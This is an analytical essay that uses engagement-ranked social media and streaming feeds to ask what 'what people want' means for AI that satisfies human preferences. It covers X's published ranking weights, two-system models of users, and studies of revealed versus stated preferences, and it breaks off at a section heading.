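# Engagement-Optimized Recommender Systems as Evidence About AI That Satisfies Human Preferences

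## How feeds are ranked, and three meanings of "what people want"

A recommender system is software that picks the few items a particular person will see from a very large stock. The best-known ones run the feeds of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X (Twitter until 2023), which are the scrolling columns of posts and videos shown when someone opens the app. The simplest feed is reverse-chronological, listing recent posts from the accounts a person follows, newest first. By default, large platforms mostly predict how each user will respond to each post instead, and put the posts with the most promising predictions at the top. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) calls this engagement-based ranking. Engagement here means any behaviour a platform can measure, such as clicks, watch time, likes,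 replies and session length.

Many people who spend hours on engagement-optimized feeds later say they regret it, and some writers on AI see this as a warning. A feed learns what people respond to and supplies it. If people would not endorse the result on reflection, then a far more capable machine built to satisfy human preferences might produce the same kind of result on a larger scale. Whether the warning holds depends largely on what a feed computes and which sense of "preference" is meant.

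### How a feed gets its order

X's feed is the easiest to examine. According to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), no other major social network has published elements of its recommendation code, though the researchers in the article thought X's January release was of little use to outsiders. Later releases added a lot.

When a user opens the app, the system first gathers candidate posts. According to the documentation that X (2026) published with its code, one component supplies recent posts from accounts the user follows, and another searches the rest of the network. The search represents the user's history and each post as separate lists of numbers, then retrieves the posts whose numbers best match the user's. Filters remove duplicates, posts the user has already seen and posts from blocked accounts.

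Next, a transformer, the type of neural network behind chat assistants, uses the user's past likes, replies and shares to predict how likely the user is to take each of many actions on each candidate post. X's documentation from May 2026 lists fifteen of these actions. Eleven are positive, such as liking, replying to, or "dwelling" on a post. The other four are negative: marking the post "not interested", muting the author, blocking the author, and reporting the post. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a guide to the code, counts about sixty predictions.

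The system combines these into one number per post:

score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

The model predicts the probability of each action, and the company sets the weights, which determine how much a reply counts relative to a like. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) lists the weights that X published on 13 August 2026: 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the link, −43.2 for "not interested" and −234 for a report. The weight on a report multiplies the chance that this particular viewer will report the post, which is on average more than a thousand times smaller than the chance of a like. X's developers added a note the next day to correct readers who had concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. Mick, a user who reads each code release, found in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the weight on "not interested" had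 gone from −43.2 in August to −55.72 by about the start of December, with a like now at 0.708.

The system then adjusts the scores. In the August settings, it multiplied the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75, and it lowered the scores of repeated posts by the same author so that no single account could fill the screen. Finally, it sorts the remaining posts by score and shows the top ones.

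The app then logs what the user does. The company adds these records to the user's history, which shapes the next request, and to the data on which it retrains its models. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, pointed out in *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023) that the code doesn't directly specify how to rank posts; models learn this from past engagement. Two models with different algorithms and the same data will usually behave more alike than two with the same algorithm and different data. The data are people's responses to what an earlier version of the feed showed them.

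A small example with invented probabilities shows how much the ranking depends on the weights. The feed has two candidate posts for one user, a friend's hiking photo and a stranger's provocative opinion about cyclists. A like has a weight of 0.5 throughout.

| | Hiking photo | Opinion about cyclists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of a like | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Probability of a reply | 0.005 | 0.03 |
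| Score if a reply counts 1 | 0.105 | 0.050 |
| Score if a reply counts 5 | 0.125 | 0.170 |

With a reply weight of 1, the photo ranks first, and with X's August weight of 5, the opinion does. The order switches at 3.2. In an older set of weights that *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* lists, a reply counted 13.5, and the opinion would score more than twice as high as the photo. The user and the predictions are the same in every case. Suppose the model also predicts a 0.2% chance that the user will mark the opinion "not interested", and a 0.02% chance for the photo. With a weight of −43.2 on that response, the scores become about 0.116 for the photo and 0.084 for the opinion, so the photo ranks first again. "The algorithm gives people what they engage with" is therefore an incomplete description, because someone has to decide which kinds of engagement count and how much weight each gets.

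### From clicks to mixtures

Platforms have changed how they measure what people want several times. According to YouTube's own account, *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021), the site ranked videos by popularity in 2008 and showed everyone the same trending page. It later personalized recommendations, using clicks as an important signal, but by 2011 the company had learned that people don't always watch the videos they click on. Someone looking for Wimbledon highlights might click on a promising thumbnail, find a fan talking about the match, and then try another video with the same result. Ranking by clicks counts both videos as successes, even though the viewer wanted neither. YouTube added watch time as a signal in 2012 and kept it even though views immediately fell by 20%.

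Watch time was also a flawed measure, because people sometimes watch videos they don't value. The engineer who wrote YouTube's account admits staying up late watching random videos instead of a language lesson or a cooking tutorial. So YouTube began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars. It counted only time spent on videos rated four or five stars as "valued watchtime", and trained a model to predict the ratings of everyone who hadn't answered. Fortune (2019) cited a spokeswoman who dated the shift towards "satisfaction" to 2016.

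Facebook's main feed is a reasonable example of how feeds are now ranked. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, updated in June 2026, covers posts from the friends, Pages and groups a user is connected to (a separate system handles suggestions from elsewhere). The system gathers all these posts, and a lightweight model cuts them down to about 500. Further models then predict, among other things, how likely the user is to scroll past a post, open it full-screen, or follow a link off Facebook, and how long the user would stay on the other site. The system combines the predictions into a relevance score and sorts the posts by it, with some mixing so that videos don't appear one after another. Meta says in a longer description that it uses over 100 prediction models. One of them predicts whether the user would call the post "worth your time", a question Meta asks in surveys. The ranking formula for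 Reels, the company's short-video feed, also includes a score trained on survey answers, according to Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026).

Large feeds in 2026 still rank posts mostly by predicting users' behaviour, though they don't simply maximize clicks.

### Why a stand-in can fail

All of these signals are proxies, measurable quantities that a system optimizes because nobody can directly measure the value of a post to the person who sees it. Meta concedes that no single prediction is a perfect gauge of value, and some have been rather poor. When Meta asked Reels viewers how well videos matched their interests, it found that its earlier rules for inferring interest had a precision of 48.3%. This means that, by the viewers' own answers, more than half of the videos those rules identified as matches did not match their interests.

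A noisy proxy can still be worth optimizing. Suppose that each post's score is its true value plus an unrelated error, and that both follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The top-scoring post out of 500 will then score about 4.3 on average, half of it true value and half error. The user therefore gets a post with a true value of about 2.15 on average, compared with 0 for a random pick and about 3.0 for the pick of a perfect judge.

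The trouble starts when the errors are not so well behaved. Some posts get enormous reactions for reasons that have little to do with value. If such freak errors are much more common than posts of freakish value, the top of the ranking fills up with them, and searching a larger pool only turns up higher scores attached to posts of about average worth. Narayanan had something similar in mind in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay when he welcomed signs that Twitter's 2023 formula ignored how long a user pauses over a tweet. Optimizing for that, he argued, amplifies trashy content that people can't help staring at. (Dwelling is on X's 2026 list.)

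Errors also grow because people change what they post to suit the ranking. When replies increase a post's reach, people write posts to provoke replies, and a reply becomes a weaker sign of a good conversation. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which says that a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. X has evidently had this problem. Mick found that X now labels posts that push people to reply and that, according to X's description of the label, predicted replies don't count toward those posts' scores. However, one switch is missing from the public code, and the rule may not be live yet.

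The formula also leaves some things out. If the score includes watch time but not sleep, nothing in it will make the system stop recommending videos at midnight.

### One evening, three preferences

Joan, a hypothetical nurse, gets home at nine and opens a video app to find out how to fix a bicycle brake. After she finds out, the app plays a clip of two drivers shouting at each other in a car park. She watches it to the end, then watches eleven more like it. When a documentary about canals comes up, she swipes it away after ten seconds. At half past eleven the app asks her to rate the last clip, and she gives it two stars out of five. If a friend asked, she would say she'd like more documentaries and fewer shouting drivers.

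Joan's revealed preference is what an observer would infer she wants from what she does, which in her case is shouting drivers. Milli and colleagues describe engagement-based ranking as optimizing for revealed preferences, because the system takes a user's engagement with a post as a sign that the user wants to see it. Joan's stated preference is what she says she wants, whether in a survey, a rating, a control or a conversation, and she says she wants canals. Her reflective preference is what she would endorse wanting after informed, unhurried thought, which nobody, including Joan, has observed.

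Joan's two stars and her remark to her friend are evidence of her reflective preference, but they may not match it. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) treats stated preferences as proxies for what users would choose after careful consideration. Joan may have given two stars because she was tired and cross with herself, and she may have said "documentaries" because it is the respectable answer. Kim and colleagues were worried about respectable answers, so they asked their participants to build a feed for an invented person instead of for themselves.

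Suppose Joan spends a whole Sunday looking over a month of her viewing history. She might conclude that canals bore her and always have, that a few idiotic clips after a shift are exactly what she wants, and that her only objection is to still being up at half past eleven. No one could have learned this from her swipes or her star ratings, because she rated clips one at a time and her complaint is about how much she watches in total. She might reach a different conclusion on another Sunday, or after talking to her sister, which makes it hard to build a system around reflective preferences. But the notion is hard to do without, because people rely on it when they say that a feed gave them what they wanted and that they wish it hadn't.

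### The larger worry

In this thought experiment, a preference-satisfying AI replaces the video app. It is a highly capable system that aims to give people what they want, however its builders specify "want", and it works. It prevents wars, cures diseases, keeps everybody safe and fed, and gives each person whatever they currently want, far better than any feed could. Joan gets her clips, or her canals, or a companion who finds all her jokes funny. She never has to learn anything difficult to get something, sit through boredom that might have turned into an interest, or deal with anyone who won't give way. Ten years later, she and everyone else want roughly what they wanted at the start. The AI has deceived and hurt nobody, and on any given evening most people would vote to keep it running. But people haven't become who they would have been without it, or developed the wants they would have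 picked up along the way. Nobody has those wants, so nobody complains that they are unmet, and a system that counts satisfied present wants would record a complete success.

Feeds may be a small, existing example of this problem. They are good evidence for the worry only if they fail their users for a reason that would also apply to an AI that satisfies human preferences. There are three rival accounts of what is happening.

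One possibility is that the platform sincerely tries to give people what they want but infers it wrongly from their behaviour, which mixes impulse with judgement. Some models of feed use split the user into an impulsive "system 1" and a forward-looking "system 2". Benevolent builders of a much more powerful AI could make the same mistake in inferring what people want.

Another possibility is that feeds aren't really failing people. People complain about feeds but keep choosing them, and perhaps the choice deserves more weight than the complaints. A 2025 survey of over 6,000 people in six countries, mentioned in eNCA's *Amusing or addictive?* (2026), found that only one in five would switch off personalised recommendations if they could. If so, feeds are not a warning about AI that satisfies human preferences.

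The third is wrong incentives. Platforms earn money from attention, so satisfying the user was never quite the goal, and even their attempts to look past clicks can end up serving the business. *Retentive Relevance*, by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, all at Meta, finds clicks and likes too noisy and proposes instead a survey measure of whether users intend to come back to the platform. On this account, feeds are evidence about companies that sell attention, and an AI whose builders did aim to satisfy people might behave quite differently.

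## The view that feeds misread their users even when they mean well

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) explains what goes wrong in feeds with an example like this one. A guest at a party eats nearly all the potato chips in a bowl, and the host, who wants everyone to have a good time, refills it. The guest finishes those chips too, and goes home wishing the host had put the bowl somewhere else. The host saw correctly what the guest ate, but wrongly concluded that the guest wanted to eat that much. The same conclusion would probably have done no harm if the bowl had held salad.

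Platforms make the host's assumption when they rank by engagement. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a platform that cares only about its users' welfare and can observe only what they do. This leaves out the pursuit of advertising money, the usual explanation for the unhappy result. If even this platform harms people, replacing greedy owners with kind ones would not be enough to fix feeds.

### Two decision-makers in one user

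In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the user's impulsive system 1 reacts only to the item on the screen, while the forward-looking system 2 compares the feed with other ways of spending the evening. (Other models divide people along similar lines, such as *Recommendation and Temptation* (2024), which scores each item separately for enrichment and temptation.) The user scrolls through a stream of items, and four numbers determine how the visit goes:

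- v is the average value of an item to system 2, for as long as system 2 is still interested.
- W is the value of the outside option, the best thing the user could be doing instead, over the time that one item takes.
- q is the probability, after each item, that system 2 still wants more.
- p is the probability that system 1 takes the next item automatically. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness", from the British word for food that is hard to stop eating.

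At the start of a visit, system 2 is getting something out of the feed. It wants one item for certain, a second with probability q, a third with probability q², and so on. The sum 1 + q + q² + … comes to 1/(1 − q) items. Then system 2 has had enough, but system 1 is faster, and system 2 can leave only when an item fails to grab system 1. The user therefore watches one extra item with probability p, a second extra item with probability p², and so on, which adds p/(1 − p) items on average. In total:

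session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

System 2 gets v from each item it wanted and nothing from the extra ones, and it gives up W for every item of either kind. So:

net welfare = v/(1 − q) − W × session length

Suppose v is 1.5 and W is 1, so an item is worth 50% more than the alternative while the interest lasts. The table shows three feeds.

| Feed | p | q | Session length | Net welfare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
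| Starting point | 0.5 | 0.9 | 11 items | +4 |
| More moreish | 0.9 | 0.9 | 19 items | −4 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.5 | 0.95 | 21 items | +9 |

Both changes to the starting feed make sessions much longer, but one more than doubles the user's welfare and the other eliminates it. A platform that sees only session lengths can't tell which has happened, and if it takes longer sessions as a sign of happier users, it will count both changes as improvements.

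The platform would not see many 19-item sessions from a user with foresight, because System 2 also decides whether to open the app. If System 2 knows roughly how visits go, it expects a net loss of 4 and stays away. Suppose the platform starts with p = 0 and gradually makes the content more moreish, while v stays at 1.5 and q at 0.9. Sessions grow from 10 items to 11 at p = 0.5, 14 at p = 0.8 and 15 at p = 5/6, while net welfare falls from 5 to 4, then 1, then 0. If p increases any further, the user quits.

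Kleinberg and colleagues call this going "cold turkey". They prove that whenever feeds differ only in moreishness, the one with the most engagement leaves the user with a net welfare of exactly zero. The platform's analysts would see a long run of successful experiments, and then the user would leave without explanation. Kleinberg and colleagues compare such users to people who publicly announce that they are deleting their accounts, who are often among the heaviest users.

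The result also limits how much harm the model can explain. A feed can cancel out all the benefit it might have brought, but people who can foresee how a typical visit will go won't keep coming back to something that makes them worse off on average. The model can produce regular users who would be better off without the app only if it includes people who underestimate p or people who never decided to visit. Kleinberg and colleagues mention videos embedded on other sites, which can start a session before system 2 has decided whether to visit.

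### The range of content a platform can choose from

A real platform chooses topics, lengths and formats rather than setting p directly. Each choice brings with it some combination of p, q and v that the platform can't observe. Kleinberg and colleagues call the set of achievable combinations the "content manifold". Whether more engagement is good for users depends on the shape of this set.

If the platform can vary only quality, so that v and q rise together while p stays at zero, the feed with the longest sessions is also the best one. If it can vary only moreishness, pursuing engagement eventually makes users quit altogether. Most real content is probably somewhere in between, because things that grab people are often also fun. If v rises steadily from 1.5 towards 1.9 as p goes from 0 towards 1, with W and q still at 1 and 0.9, net welfare climbs from 5 at p = 0 to 6 at p = 0.5, then falls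 to zero near p = 0.9, where sessions last almost 19 items. In this case the best feed is fairly moreish, and a platform that removed everything tempting would make its users slightly worse off.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the most engaging feed can be worse than the best one only if it is more moreish or keeps system 2 interested for longer with items that are worth less. Joan, the nurse who opened a video app to learn how to fix a bicycle brake, could have learned it from one clear video or from a rambling series. Suppose p is zero, so she never acts on impulse, and the series lowers v from 1.5 to 1.2 and raises q from 0.9 to 0.95. Her session doubles from 10 items to 20 because she needs more videos to get what she came for, and her net welfare drops from 5 to 4.

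They also give conditions under which engagement is a safe guide to welfare: no content is very moreish, and all of it has roughly the same value. Suppose p never exceeds 0.05, v always stays within 0.01 of 1.5, and the best feed would hold the user for ten items. Then a platform that maximizes engagement gives the user at most about 0.28 less net welfare than the best feed, which gives roughly 5. Engagement can track welfare in other cases too, such as when only quality varies. But the bound above requires content of nearly uniform value, which seems unlikely on an app that carries both canal documentaries and videos of fights in car parks. It is more plausible within a narrow category. On a conference poster, Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of calculus tutorials, where the one with the most views might be the best.

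A platform can learn something about its manifold by looking beyond session length. Suppose two users both have v = 1.5 and q = 0.9, but one has an outside option worth 1 and the other has one worth 1.2. At p = 0.7 both use the feed, for about 12.3 items each. At p = 0.8 the user with the better outside option quits, and the other stays for 14 items. The average session among remaining users rises, but total use falls by more than two-fifths. Kleinberg and colleagues take this pattern of fewer visitors and longer visits as a sign of chips. The platform can also look at how users respond to break reminders. These make little difference to people who still want to be there, so if many users leave as soon as a reminder appears, the content was probably keeping them past the point where they wanted to stop.

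### Losing value without any impulsiveness

In *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024) find a large loss for users who have no inner conflict. In their model, the platform shows two items at each visit, and the user picks the better one or ignores both and does something else. The value of each option varies randomly from visit to visit. Popular items have an average value of 1 to everyone, and doing something else has an average value of zero. Niche items are, on average, worth a lot to a small fraction of users and −1 to everyone else, which averages to zero across all users. If 1% of users are fans, for example, a niche item is worth an average of 99 to each of them.

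When fans are rare enough, a platform maximizes engagement by showing everyone two popular items forever. People then pick one of them about 84% of the time. The platform has no reason to look for the fans, because a choice counts the same whether the person loves the item or is mildly amused by it.

Besbes and colleagues compare this with a policy that first shows one popular item and one niche item, then switches to two popular ones once the user's choices suggest that the user isn't a fan. When fans are very rare, a user who isn't one passes over the first niche item about 91% of the time, so the experiment usually ends after a single visit. The loss in engagement depends on how much the platform values future visits. If it values only the present visit, the exploring policy lowers engagement by 10.6% and raises value to users by 29.3%. If it counts each future visit as worth 99.9% of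 the one before, the policy lowers engagement by 0.011% and raises value to users by 53.7%.

The 53.7% follows from the model's assumptions and does not estimate what YouTube's viewers are missing. Showing only popular items gives users an average value of 1.86 per visit. Finding the fans of niche content adds about 1 to that average, because Besbes and colleagues assume that fans become more enthusiastic as they become rarer (1% of users times 99 is about 1). Nearly all of the gain goes to these few users. When Besbes and colleagues ran simulations in which the platform started with no knowledge of users' tastes, engagement and value still diverged, but only if few enough users liked the niche content.

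The imbalance between the two numbers matters more than the size of either. If a far-sighted platform could make its users much better off by giving up a hundredth of a percent of engagement, greed would hardly explain why it didn't. A more natural explanation would be that it doesn't know it could, because it doesn't measure anything that would show this.

### Hurried choices as a test

These models show only that misreading could cause the damage. If the view is right, an algorithm should misread people more when it learns from hurried behaviour than from considered behaviour. Agan, Davenport and colleagues tested this in *Automating Automaticity* (2023) using people's favouritism towards their own group, which earlier psychological research had found to be stronger in snap decisions.

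The researchers asked 981 people to choose four films from recommendations by strangers, and randomly assigned the strangers names that signalled race and gender. Some participants had 15 minutes and a slow clock, while others had five minutes and a clock that counted down in milliseconds. Participants with more time were 1.4 percentage points more likely to choose a film when the recommender seemed to belong to their own group, compared with 3.1 points for rushed participants. The researchers then trained one ranking algorithm on the unhurried choices and another on the hurried ones. The algorithm trained on unhurried choices ranked own-group recommendations about one place above the others, and the one trained on hurried choices ranked them 2.7 places above.

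A second experiment, with 753 white men, supports the claim about algorithms but not the psychology that is supposed to explain it. The men's own choices showed no significant favouritism whether or not they were rushed, and the estimate was slightly higher when they were not. The algorithms still differed in the predicted direction (3.3 places versus 1.9).

Agan and colleagues also had 662 American Facebook users share their screens and rate how much they wanted to see each friend's post among the first 60 items in their feed. Posts by friends of the user's own race appeared 1.19 places higher than posts by other friends that the user wanted to see just as much. In India, where the researchers looked at religion instead of race, the gap was 1.11 places. They detected no gap in "People You May Know", Facebook's list of suggested friends, which users say they consider more carefully.

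This fits the theory, but the two Facebook algorithms differ in many ways besides how hastily people use them. For suggested friends, the researchers asked how familiar each person was, not whether the user wanted to be friends. The error was also small, about one place in a list of 60. The study is decent evidence that feeds pick up habits their users don't endorse, but it doesn't show how much of people's regret this explains.

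### Is system 2 the real person?

All the welfare figures in the two-system model depend on counting system 2's wants as the person's own. Kleinberg and colleagues say they are taking the long-run self's side, and they treat system 1 as an obstacle to it. In *The Inversion Problem* (2023), which the three wrote with the economist Jens Ludwig, they add that no one can hope to measure true preferences, "whatever that may even mean".

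The results depend heavily on this assumption. In the 19-item feed, the model gives the nine extra items no value. If the user's enjoyment of them counts for something, and each is worth 0.45, less than half as much as the alternative, net welfare rises from −4 to just above zero and the visit is worthwhile. The results are just as sensitive to W, the value of the outside option. Someone may compare an evening of clips with an evening of learning Italian, when the realistic alternative was watching television. If W is really 0.75 instead of 1, the same visit leaves the user 0.75 better off, even if the extra items are worth nothing. People who regret their time on a feed could be overestimating the value of what they would have done instead.

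Deliberation isn't always wiser than impulse, either. *The Inversion Problem* cites research in which automatic responses did better than deliberate ones, sometimes substantially, in predictable situations where people had plenty of practice.

The model withstands some of this criticism because system 2 does not have to be high-minded. Kleinberg and colleagues give it a target number of chips, which may well be more than zero. If Joan still liked idiotic clips after her Sunday of reflection, her system 2 would place a high value on them. Some philosophers reject the idea of a truer inner self altogether, but the argument about feeds needs only a weaker claim, that Joan regularly watches past the point at which she would rather stop and the app records the extra clips as a success.

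Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, have since moved away from the idea that one part of a person is the real one. They define the target as what people would choose if they carefully considered all the information available at the time, and call this "reflective equilibrium", a term from the philosopher John Rawls. Any departure from it in what people actually choose is an error. They point out that recommender systems implicitly rely on these errors cancelling out once the system has accounted for who is choosing and what they are choosing. The errors would cancel out if people watched too much one night and too little the next, but if nearly everyone errs towards watching one more clip, the system will treat that error as a preference.

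They also suggest checking whether a choice is close to the target by giving a small random sample of people extra information and suggestions. Those who have already thought things through should be less likely to change their minds. This improves on simply declaring system 2 to be right, because it gives an observable result that could go either way. The test is still imperfect, because a stubborn person would pass it too.

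### What this predicts for other systems

If feeds fail because they infer what people want from their behaviour, then other systems that learn this way should fail similarly, even when their builders mean well. *The Inversion Problem* describes a hypothetical smart pantry that orders food based on what its owner eats, and whose manufacturer profits only if the owner is happy with it in the long run. The pantry reliably keeps the milk stocked. But the owner has a weakness for Doritos, and had been controlling it by buying only small bags. Because every bag gets eaten, the pantry starts ordering big ones. More data would help it predict what the owner will eat, but would not solve this problem, because the owner wants to eat fewer Doritos than they do when big bags are in the house.

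The same thing can happen with experts. Developers often train software for reading X-rays on radiologists' past diagnoses. Radiologists may make up to 25% more errors at the end of a shift than at the beginning, and software that predicts their diagnoses perfectly will reproduce the errors they make when tired.

Even a highly intelligent system can't work out people's real wants from their behaviour alone, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They treat behaviour as the result of two unknowns, what a person wants and the process that turns those wants into actions, including every bias and weakness. For any set of wants, some process would produce exactly the behaviour observed. Joan's evening fits someone who loves shouting drivers and chooses well, someone who prefers canals but has poor self-control,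 and even someone who hates shouting drivers and always does the opposite of what she wants.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that the usual remedy, preferring the simplest explanation, doesn't help. The simplest explanations include absurd ones, such as that a person wants nothing and simply behaves this way, or that every action is exactly what the person wanted. Any sensible account of a person's wants and weaknesses also has a counterpart of about the same complexity in which the person wants the opposite. Their proof assumes the observer knows exactly how the person behaves in every situation, so more data or computing power wouldn't solve the problem.

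An assumption about what people want or how they go wrong does get around the proof, but the observer can't derive that assumption from the behaviour itself. People constantly make such assumptions about each other, and often agree. The two-system model is one of them, since it doesn't count items watched after system 2 has lost interest. So the proof doesn't rule out a machine learning what people want, but it does show that someone has to tell the machine which behaviour to discount. If nobody does, the machine will follow whatever view its design implies. In engagement-based ranking, that view is that people's behaviour is a good enough guide to what they want.

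The view also predicts that feeds will err toward users' quick reactions. According to *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026), quick emotional reactions are over-represented in the data platforms collect, especially where people produce a lot of it. A system that learns from everything a person does will therefore learn mostly from what they do fast. Kleinberg and colleagues compare a platform with an enormous stock of content to a host who can bioengineer the chips.

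Users can teach the algorithm by changing their behaviour. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) shows what this takes. In its model, system 2 decides whether to open an item, system 1 decides how long to stay, and the algorithm maximizes the total time spent. Suppose Joan watches for 12 minutes after opening a clip of shouting drivers and for 4 after opening a canal film. If she always opens the canal film, recommending the drivers still produces more viewing time unless she opens that clip less than a third of the time. Each time she refuses it, she gives up a small pleasure now in return for better recommendations later.

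Shirali finds that people can steer the algorithm toward their own interests if they look further ahead than a critical horizon. Otherwise, they end up serving the algorithm's goal. The horizon can be long, and looking that far ahead is hard for someone tired after work. But it becomes much shorter if the app lets people signal that they don't want something through a little extra effort, even just one more click.

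## The view that people's choices are the better guide

Defenders of revealed preference doubt that anyone is qualified to tell a machine which behaviour to discount. Joan asked for canal documentaries but swiped one away when it appeared. In their view, the swipe is better evidence of what she wants, because watching the documentary would have taken an hour, while asking for it took no effort and made her sound like a person who watches them.

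### Words, clicks and monthly payments

Someone who works on Netflix's recommender made many of the arguments for this view in an online forum debate about whether such systems serve their users. Only a small fraction of Netflix's users rate anything. Each app takes up a small part of a person's day, so people don't want to put work into improving it, and customization features often fail because no one uses them. A platform that relied on what people say they want would get information mostly from the few who give feedback, while viewing records cover everyone.

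Unused controls are weak evidence that people are content, though, because someone who can't find a setting, or doubts that it does anything, will also leave it alone. And if we distrust what people say because saying it takes little effort, the same objection applies to clicks. Watching one more clip takes Joan perhaps fifteen seconds, not much longer than giving a star rating. Watching twelve takes much longer, but she never decided to watch twelve. If choices deserve more trust when people give up more to make them, the choices to trust are large, deliberate ones, such as paying for a service every month.

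The Netflix employee's argument rests on that choice. Netflix earns money from subscriptions, not from hours watched. If people pay for what they want, the company has good reason to provide it, and the service can fail to match what people want only if their spending also fails to match it.

The employee also asked whether, if Netflix recommended what people said they wanted and more of them cancelled, their true preference was not to have Netflix. The employee thought the answer was unclear, and it is. Joan might cancel because canals bore her, in which case she misstated her preference. She might cancel because she now watches one good film a week and can borrow it from the library, in which case the change helped her even though Netflix lost a customer. Or she might cancel because the canal films keep coming up on nights when she is too tired for them, and then miss them by spring. Netflix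 would see the same cancellation in all three cases. It could ask her six months later whether she was glad she left, but then it would be relying on what she says.

A subscription also shows only that the service as a whole is worth more to the subscriber than its price, not that it is as good for them as it could be. In the potato-chip model, users quit only when a visit no longer benefits them on balance. One good drama series can justify a month's fee even if the rest of the homepage wastes the subscriber's time.

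Companies that charge a subscription also rely on proxies. Netflix's recommender optimizes signals such as plays and thumbs ratings as stand-ins for whether members will stay in the long run, according to *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026). So Netflix has a better reason than most companies to care whether people are satisfied, but it still has to guess from their behaviour. The big social feeds are mostly free, so their users don't even decide each month whether to keep paying.

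### What personalization does for consumers

The Netflix employee was certain that people would rather have Netflix's recommendations than random ones. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025) fitted a model of daily choices to the records of two million American users, then used it to predict how engagement would change if Netflix swapped its system for a simpler one. Engagement would fall by 16% with random recommendations, by 12% if everyone were shown the most popular titles, and by 4% if Netflix went back to the type of algorithm it used ten years earlier.

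Zielnicki and colleagues also asked why people who are recommended a title are so much likelier to watch it than an average user who isn't. They found that 51.3% of the difference comes from the system selecting people who were already inclined to watch, and 6.8% from the effect of showing the title to anyone. The remaining 41.9% comes from targeting, which means finding people on whom a recommendation has an unusually large effect. A large targeting effect could mean that the system matches people well with titles, as a defender of revealed preference would say, or that it finds the people who are least able to resist them. The researchers think better retention should reflect some benefit to users, but they don't make precise claims about how much.

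Aridor and colleagues studied a smaller change experimentally. For 60 days in early 2025, Netflix froze the recommender for some of 8.6 million subscribers and kept improving it for the others. Those with the improved version watched for 0.37% longer. They also found 1.3% more titles that they watched for at least 45 minutes (or to the end, if the title was shorter), and gave 0.57% more positive ratings. The average title they played was about as good a match as before. This mildly supports the view's defenders, because the extra viewing doesn't look like junk. However, Netflix can't learn from a positive rating whether the viewer would rather have spent the time sleeping.

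Shopping offers a measure closer to welfare, called consumer surplus, which is the difference between what a buyer would have been willing to pay and what the buyer actually pays. In *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings*, Donnelly, Kanodia and Morozov used a large randomized experiment in which an online retailer showed some shoppers personalized rankings and others a single bestseller list. Shoppers with personalized rankings searched and bought more. The researchers then used a model of how people search and how the retailer ranks products to infer what the ranking was designed to achieve. The retailer gave some weight to its own profit, but consumer surplus still rose substantially. The researchers suggest that retailers may favour consumers to keep them.

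This result counts against the assumption that a company's profit motive must make its rankings bad for users. But it is circular as a defence of trusting choices. The experiment itself showed that people searched and bought more, while the gain in surplus comes from a model that infers what products are worth to shoppers from what they search for and buy. If shoppers regularly bought things they regretted, the model would count many of those purchases as gains. That may not matter much for someone comparing sofas, who has time to think and has to pay, but it matters more for a feed, where people choose every few seconds and pay nothing.

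### Highbrow films on the shelf

*Highbrow Films Gather Dust* (Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman, 2009) uses four months of records from Quickflix, an Australian company that rented DVDs by post. Customers kept a ranked list of films, and Quickflix posted the next one whenever they returned a disc. The most popular plan let them keep three discs at home for as long as they liked, with no late fees. Customers therefore chose twice, first when they listed films for some future evening and again when they picked a disc to watch that night.

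The researchers had 145 Americans rate films as ones people should watch for their long-term benefits or want to watch for immediate enjoyment. They used the ratings of 500 films to estimate a score for all 17,258 in the catalogue. The film with the strongest "should" score was *Kokoda Frontline*, a 1942 war documentary. Across 101,545 rentals by 4,474 customers, people kept "should" films longer. The difference was modest. The same customer would keep *Kokoda Frontline* about a day and a half longer than *Alien vs. Predator*, according to the estimates.

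The researchers also looked at 11,964 pairs of films that a customer had rented one after the other. Customers returned the pair in reverse order 13.3% of the time when the first film was the more highbrow of the two, and 11.3% of the time when it was the less highbrow.

Milkman and colleagues interpret this as present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to whatever is enjoyable right now. If they are right, a company that learned only from what people watched first would underestimate how much they wanted documentaries. But the same data can support the view that choices are the better guide. Most customers returned the films in the order they had planned, and reversals were nearly as common when the highbrow film came second as when it came first, though the true effect may be larger, since in some pairs the second disc must have arrived after the customer had watched the first. It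 can also be sensible to keep a documentary for the rare evening when one is in the mood for it.

Milkman and colleagues asked 121 people who remembered returning films out of order about this possibility. About 31% said they had been saving the "should" film for the right mood, while 64.5% said the other film was simply more appealing at the time. Customers also delayed less as they gained experience. A customer with one standard deviation more rentals had a delay nearly 40% smaller, which would be odd if delaying had been wise. This isn't conclusive, because practice might also teach people to predict their moods. But experienced customers kept ordering highbrow films and watched them sooner, rather than switching to trashier ones, so it is hard to believe that people listed the documentaries only to look good.

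The list and the evening's pick are both choices, and they conflict, so trusting people's choices doesn't settle which one to follow.

### The rational self that nobody has found

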